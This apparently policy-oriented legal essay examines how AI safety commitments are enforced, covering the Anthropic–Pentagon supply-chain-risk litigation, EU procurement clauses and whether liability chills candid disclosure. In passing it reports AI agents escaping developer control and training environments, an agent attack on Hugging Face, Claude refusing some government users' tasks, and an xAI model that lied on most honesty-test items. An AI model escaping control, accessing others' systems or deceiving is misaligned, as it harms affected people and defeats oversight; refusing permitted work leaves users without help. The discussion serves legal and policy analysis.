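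Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, and in July 2025 gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude, Anthropic's model, on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. Officials told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In a January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

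Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the military must follow the law but need not accept a vendor's extra conditions, and that no company should have a veto over operations. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions.

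Anthropic's reliability argument is stronger than its surveillance argument, because a developer knows a great deal about how its model fails. The surveillance question is more clearly one for Congress. The Pentagon's objection to having to call a vendor during an operation is also reasonable, but it could have avoided this by choosing a different vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

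On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March, Hegseth issued formal exclusions under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

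### Two courts and two definitions of risk

The definitions come from the California order and from the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions or "otherwise manipulate" it, including to deny its function |
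| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in early December 2026 | Set aside, subject to any appeal | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March. In August she gave Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them on undisputed facts without a trial. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied section 3252.

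Lin's best evidence came from the government. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as something that had raised the risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic also showed that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked, but she objected to the wider punishment.

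The D.C. Circuit decided the case under the broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the buyer needs, whatever their motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. Lin had given less weight to one of these refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

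On free speech, the majority relied on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it work, and the Pentagon acted against it only when contract negotiations failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The timing is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal triggered the exclusion, but it does less to explain Hegseth's announcement that contractors could not do even unrelated business with Anthropic.

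Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the statute covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits it had disclosed. Her reading seems better to me, because a restriction that the buyer can read before signing has little in common with sabotage. But the majority has a fair textual point, since Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "an adversary" in the other. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues for the government on practical grounds that a vendor that can withhold or restrict critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

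The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, so both rulings can stand. In practice, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defence work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

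### Safeguards as evidence of risk

The majority cited Anthropic's own safety practices to help justify the exclusion. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, its model specification, which it wrote to make the model trustworthy. The majority described this training and treated it as one of the restrictions that could stop Claude from doing what the Pentagon wanted.

The same reasoning could apply to safety frameworks. A developer that promises to restrict or withdraw a model once it crosses a danger threshold may have to deny customers that model. Under the majority's reading, an official could call that a supply-chain risk, but would still have to find that excluding the vendor was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on a safety framework, and a court might treat a withdrawal over a bioweapons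 danger differently from a disagreement about warfare. Still, Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also objects to the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors.

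### The EU's model clauses

European public bodies can use model contractual clauses when buying AI. A group of procurement specialists, with the European Commission's support, updated the clauses in March 2025 to match the AI Act. One version covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing, and a lighter version covers other systems.

The high-risk version requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the contract, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and meet agreed levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. The buyer can audit the supplier and demand corrections, whereas an American agency under M-26-04 mostly receives documents. A European city can also impose these duties by contract on a system that the Act does not class as high-risk.

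The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer has to attach them to a complete contract. They do not cover payment, liability or governing law, so the consequences of a breach depend on the rest of the contract. They apply to AI systems rather than the general-purpose models those systems are built on, so a buyer that wanted to enforce a developer's safety framework would have to add it to the contract, much as a private customer would. The EU also has no general equivalent of the US False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue for three times the public's loss.

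### How far buying power reaches

The 800-171 clause works largely because many defence contractors depend on the Pentagon's business and cannot refuse its terms. Frontier developers have other customers, so they can more easily refuse. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, about 0.25 per cent of the $81.3 billion it raised in November.

Anthropic stood to lose much more than that agreement, because the exclusion also covered contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. The company gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms. A government might find it just as hard to make a determined developer accept an extra safeguard.

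The Pentagon could also buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Such competition weakens a vendor's limits when the buyer dislikes them, but it could strengthen safeguards if the buyer required them of bidders.

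The safety terms in a government contract depend on what the government wants. An agency worried about AI agents escaping human control could require outside tests, inspect the results before paying, and sue under the False Claims Act if the vendor lied. Under different leadership, the same agency could drop those terms from the next contract without a vote in Congress.

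## Effects on candid disclosure

Most legal routes to enforcing a safety document depend on the developer's own words. Attorneys general quote its blog posts, investors quote its prospectus, and injured people cite its test results. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to put less in writing. If developers took that advice, the public would know less about dangerous models because of laws meant to make developers keep their promises.

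### The chilling argument

Suppose engineers write in a report that agents can escape from a training environment. After an accident, a claimant obtains the report in discovery, or finds it summarised in the company's system card, and uses it to prove that the company knew about the danger. When they next find a flaw, the engineers describe it vaguely or discuss it only by phone, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

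Each step predicts something that an outsider could look for.

| Step | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|
| The company records a risk | Reports, test results or incident logs that name a specific danger |
| The record gets out | The record, or a quotation from it, in a system card, a complaint or a court file |
| It becomes evidence of knowledge | A judge who admits it for that purpose, or larger settlements for claimants who have such records |
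| The next record is vaguer or missing | Later documents on the same subject that are less specific, with no similar change at companies that face no new legal risk |

The last step is the hardest to test because researchers can't observe a report that nobody wrote. Trade secrets or competition can also make reports vaguer. The best evidence would compare how companies' safety frameworks changed after SB 53 took effect. Suppose researchers scored each framework for specificity before and after that date. If the scores of large developers fell by six points and those of developers outside the Act fell by two, the law might explain the four-point difference. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

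The third step depends on what the claimant has to prove, because a missing record protects a company against some claims and does little against others. A California jury can award punitive damages for conscious disregard of others' safety, so a company that never learned of a danger is better off. It is also better off under the computer-crime statute in the Hugging Face class action, which requires knowledge. But ordinary negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known, so a developer that avoided looking can still lose. Knowledge matters even less in a strict-liability claim for defective design.

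### Risk statements in the nonprofits' suit

The suit that four nonprofits filed on 12 November 2026 shows claimants attempting the first three steps. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

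- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that can escape their developers' control.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups open their complaint with the summer's escapes, then turn to the companies' statements. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Mark Zuckerberg's concerns about keeping control of superintelligence. The newest statement is from Anthropic, which warned in an amended registration statement, filed two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry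 might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The groups use these statements to argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. Most are weak evidence, because they are opinions about AI in general, some more than a decade old. A test report on a particular model would be much stronger evidence. The statements do make it awkward for the companies to dismiss catastrophic risk as science fiction.

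These claimants agree that the companies were frank, but argue that building the systems is unlawful anyway. Candour therefore gives the defendants little protection, although in a deception case a company can answer that it warned everybody.

The Unfair Competition Law also requires the groups, as private claimants, to show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that diverting resources can meet this requirement if the organisation was already pursuing the mission that the practice threatened. No court appears to have ruled on the groups' claims as of early December.

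The suit is too recent to show whether executives will become more guarded. They have talked about extinction for more than ten years, but they had little reason to expect a lawsuit like this one. Anthropic could hardly have left the insurance warning out of its registration statement, since investors can sue over omissions, but interviews and blog posts are easier to cut.

Developers can also be sued for acting on their fears. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

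### What Nike stopped publishing

Nike is the best-known example of a company that published less because of a ruling. It issued its first corporate responsibility report in 2001. In May 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Kasky v. Nike* that the company's statements about factory conditions could count as commercial speech. Nike then decided not to publish a report for 2002 and limited its public appearances and media work in California, citing the ruling as the reason for both decisions.

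In June 2003 the US Supreme Court dismissed Nike's appeal without deciding it. Nike settled that September by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. In April 2005 Nike published a new report that named more than 700 supplier factories and described abuses its own auditors had found.

This is unusually direct evidence, because Nike itself gave the legal reason and the timing fits. But Nike was asking the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, and a cancelled report helped it argue that the ruling harmed public debate. It also resumed reporting, in more detail than before, while *Kasky* was still binding in California. The lawsuit seems to have stopped Nike's reporting for about three years, after which pressure from customers, campaigners and investors probably mattered more than the legal risk.

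### Evidence from investors, doctors and hacked companies

Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk tested the fourth step on a larger scale in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009). They compared what companies told investors before and after 827 class actions over their disclosures, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies provided less information after they were sued, even though Congress had created the safe harbour for forecasts in 1995. But sued companies are often in financial trouble, so they may have disclosed less because there was less they could confidently predict.

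A survey of doctors offers evidence against the claim that legal risk discourages disclosure. The physician Thomas Gallagher and colleagues (2006) asked 2,637 doctors in Canada and two American states about telling patients of medical errors. American doctors face a greater risk of malpractice suits, so the claim implies that they would be less willing to disclose, but the two groups had similar attitudes and experiences. About 98% of the doctors supported disclosing serious errors, though doctors who say this in a survey may still keep quiet after a real mistake.

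The closest parallel to AI comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and the investigators whom companies hire after a breach. They found that lawyers often took charge of these investigations to keep the results out of court. Some lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements, pressed them not to write a report, or restricted who could see the findings.

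The interviewees describe the fourth step from their own experience and name litigation as the cause. Interviews cannot show how often it happens, and people with complaints may be more likely to agree to talk. But an AI developer investigating an escaped agent is in much the same position as a hacked company, and may hire some of the same law firms.

### When disclosure pays

Legal risk can also push companies to disclose. Douglas Skinner, in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), found that companies announced large earnings disappointments ahead of schedule about 25% of the time, compared with less than 10% for other earnings news. Warning early reduces the number of investors who can complain that they bought shares at an inflated price.

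Joel Houston and colleagues found more support for this in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019). They studied three legal events that changed companies' risk of being sued, and compared the affected companies with similar ones. Companies issued more earnings forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell, and the difference was mostly in forecasts of bad news.

These results are compatible with those of Rogers and Van Buskirk. The threat of being sued for hiding bad news encourages companies to reveal it, but companies that are sued over something they said learn to say less. AI developers probably have less incentive to disclose problems early, because a flaw in a model may never become public, whereas bad earnings come out within months anyway.

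Hospitals offer a more encouraging example. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after it had fully adopted the policy. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the policy may account for only part of the drop. AI developers would also find the policy harder to copy, because a hospital knows which patient to approach, but a developer that publishes a flaw cannot settle in advance with people its model has not yet hurt.

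A company also benefits from its own records because they help it prevent accidents. Suppose a flaw gives a developer a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $200 million, an expected loss of $4 million. Its engineers could write a frank report on the flaw, but if the accident still happened, the report would add $50 million in punitive damages.

| Chance of an accident after the report | Expected loss with the report | Better to write it? |
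|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| 1.6% | $4 million | No difference |
| 1.8% | $4.5 million | No |

In this example, the company benefits on balance from writing the report if doing so leads it to cut the risk by more than a fifth. Any engineer who intends to fix the flaw would expect a larger reduction. But the figures cover only an internal report. Publishing it mostly helps other developers and the public, so the company bears the legal risk and gets a small part of the benefit. Lawsuits are therefore likely to discourage publication more than internal record-keeping.

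Some published admissions protect a company legally, because a company that has disclosed a gap in its safeguards is harder to accuse of deception or false claims. The company gets this protection by disclosing the gap before anyone relies on the company, and gets much less if it admits the gap after an accident.

### Anthropic's third policy

The most discussed case of a developer retreating from its promises is version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026.

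| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fall short | In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | No general promise to pause if competitors carry on |
| Future safeguards | Required standards for each level of danger | A roadmap of public goals that Anthropic may miss |
| Reports | Assessments of particular models against the thresholds | Regular reports on risk across its models, with outside review in some cases |

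Anthropic gave mainly practical and commercial reasons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). In its announcement, Anthropic also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, the lack of government action, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

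Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force an expensive slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

A safety promise can discourage honest testing even if no court will enforce it. Legal enforcement would make the problem worse, because a company that found a dangerous capability would have to delay or face a lawsuit.

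Commercial pressure and legal fear should change a document in different ways. A company worried about competitors drops the promises that are most burdensome to keep, whether or not anyone can sue over them, while one worried about lawsuits drops the statements that a claimant could easily prove false, even those that are easy to keep, or moves its promises to a document that the law doesn't cover. Version 3 looks more like a response to commercial pressure, because Anthropic gave up its most burdensome promise but agreed to publish regular risk reports, which give claimants more statements to check.

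Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the Act. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises therefore stayed in a voluntary document, while the document the state can enforce contains vague ones. Gallagher is writing for the Midas Project, the watchdog that accuses OpenAI of violating SB 53, and this criticism does not prove why Anthropic separated the documents. The separation also protects Anthropic only partly, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers both documents.

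OpenAI published a more specific framework in May 2026 and was then accused of ignoring its new risk tiers. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that specific promises are dangerous.

xAI had a similar experience before the Act was in force. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, Gallagher reports, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody could have caught xAI out so easily if it had promised only to "consider" honesty.

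However, companies used vague wording before these laws took effect, so fear of SB 53 cannot explain that earlier wording, though a general fear of litigation might. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues accept that some flexibility may be sensible when the science is uncertain.

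### Outside evaluators and OpenAI's dismissals

Developers also share confidential information with outside evaluators. One of the best known is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026.

The following month, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency also planned to request information from METR, according to Constantin (2026) in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) calls METR "a prominent safety watchdog".

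The FTC's first demands went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and demands to outside AI organisations were to follow. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Nobody appears to have confirmed by early December that METR had received a demand.

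An FTC request for METR's records would not be an accusation against METR. But a developer that expects an evaluator's notes to reach a regulator may share less, or allow the evaluator to write less down. This risk is smaller than it would be if the notes were published, because federal law exempts material from public records requests when the FTC obtains it through compulsory demands. The FTC also has a good reason to request the notes, since they may be the only evidence about a developer's conduct that the developer did not write.

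OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised a related concern about contact with evaluators. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October 2026. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, and OpenAI answered the next day.

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job | All three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, in a pattern that went beyond sharing it with an evaluator |
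| Wang | OpenAI told her the reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting | OpenAI has not published details about individuals |
| Balesni | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material | OpenAI has not published details about individuals |
| Safety concerns | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests | The decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

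The table combines ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) with Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed what information it says the three researchers mishandled, and no outside review appears to have tested either account. Neither side appears to have said that fear of litigation played a part, so the case is not evidence that liability makes companies secretive.

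The researchers wrote that messages about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke cannot be sure how to avoid breaking it. But the researchers no longer work at OpenAI and are in a dispute with it. A staff survey, or a fall in the number of concerns employees raise internally, would be better evidence. The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and OpenAI said it agreed.

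Contracts limited employees' candour well before the current lawsuits. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Their letter, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), asked developers not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

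### Ways to protect candour

Legislators and courts have tried several ways of encouraging people to be frank about danger. Each one takes something different from injured people.

| Remedy | What it protects | What injured people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule of Evidence 407 | A repair or other safety measure taken after an injury | The repair as proof of negligence or a defect |
| Self-critical analysis privilege | A company's confidential review of its own failures | The review, but not the underlying facts |
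| Aviation reporting | People who report near misses and minor violations | Little, because accidents are excluded |
| Patient safety reporting | Analysis that a hospital sends to a patient safety organisation | The analysis, but not the medical records |
| Year 2000 disclosure act | Honest public statements about a specific computer problem | Claims over careless errors, and some statements as evidence |
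| Whistleblower protection | Employees who report danger through approved channels | Nothing |
| Mandatory disclosure | The public's access to information | Nothing |

**Later repairs.** Under Rule 407, which applies in federal courts, if OpenAI strengthens its containment after an attack, a victim generally cannot use the change to prove that the old containment was negligent, but can use it if OpenAI claims that better containment was impossible. The rule encourages companies to fix problems without waiting for a trial to end. It does less to encourage candour, because many federal courts apply it only to the repair and not to the investigation that led to it, so an engineer's frank report on what went wrong could still reach the jury. In California's state courts, *Ault* removes even the protection for repairs in strict liability cases.

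**Internal reviews.** A federal court in Washington recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), which concerned hospital staff meetings about patients' care. Other courts have mostly resisted extending it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies already have strong reasons to hold them, above all to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. A California appeals court rejected the privilege entirely in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), because state law does not let judges create new privileges. A developer in San Francisco therefore probably has no such protection for its internal reviews.

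Companies can try to use the privilege for communications with lawyers instead, but it does not reliably protect technical reports. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank had arranged the work through its lawyers, but the privilege did not protect the report because the bank would have needed much the same one for business reasons. A court could likewise order a company to hand over an evaluator's report on an escaped agent.

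Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

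The Aviation Safety Reporting System works partly because NASA receives the reports but does not regulate airlines. A similar system for AI could collect reports of agents that tried and failed to escape, so that developers could learn from them before anyone was hurt. When a plane crashes, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of damages suits. Victims' families can still use the facts its investigators gathered, but they have to hire their own expert to draw conclusions from them.

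The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports and analysis that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which study errors across many hospitals. This protection disadvantages patients who sue more than similar protection disadvantages claimants in aviation cases, because a hospital's own account of what went wrong may be the clearest evidence in the case.

Protected reporting may also attract mostly trivial reports. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations companies reported were typically less serious than those the agency discovered. An AI developer with similar protection might report many harmless glitches but not disclose that one of its agents had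 accessed someone else's server.

**The Year 2000 precedent.** In the late 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Companies were reluctant to tell one another what they knew, because a mistaken assurance could lead to a lawsuit. Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. Under the Act, anyone suing over a false statement about the problem generally had to prove that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. A company could also label a statement as a readiness disclosure, and claimants then generally could not use it to prove that its contents were true.

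The Act did not excuse the failures themselves. A customer whose computers broke down could still sue the supplier, but might have to prove the case without the supplier's published admissions. Congress also limited the protection to statements made by July 2001 and did not extend it to securities filings in investors' suits.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act is probably the best model for a law on AI disclosures, because it protects honest warnings and leaves liars liable. But the Year 2000 problem had a known cause and a fixed date, and suppliers and customers both wanted to solve it quickly. The dangers of AI models have no end date, so temporary protection from liability could easily become permanent. Applied to AI, the Act's protections would also make it harder to punish the careless reassurances that SB 53 now forbids.

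SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A developer cannot use a contract to stop them. The protections do not disadvantage claimants and may give them a witness.

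The Act's list of recipients omits journalists and outside evaluators, so the Act alone would not protect an employee who talked to METR. Adding evaluators to the list would protect that employee, but a developer would need some assurance that the evaluator could keep real secrets. Whistleblower protection also works only if somebody has noticed the problem, and it could make managers more careful about whom they tell.

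A law that requires a report prevents a company from staying silent, and there is some evidence that it also changes conduct. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. During that time, a federal rule began to require larger suppliers to mail customers an annual report on water quality. They estimated that the rule cut those suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%. This result may not apply to SB 53, because a water report has to list particular contaminants against fixed limits, while SB 53 lets a developer choose most of what it measures.

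SB 53 also exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, which gives developers less reason to leave out embarrassing details. But a victim may not learn that a report exists. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring developers to publish the basic facts of each incident, such as when it happened, which model was involved and whose systems were affected, while keeping the engineers' analysis of the causes confidential. Victims would then know enough to bring a claim, and could still request the analysis in discovery unless the legislature also made it privileged.
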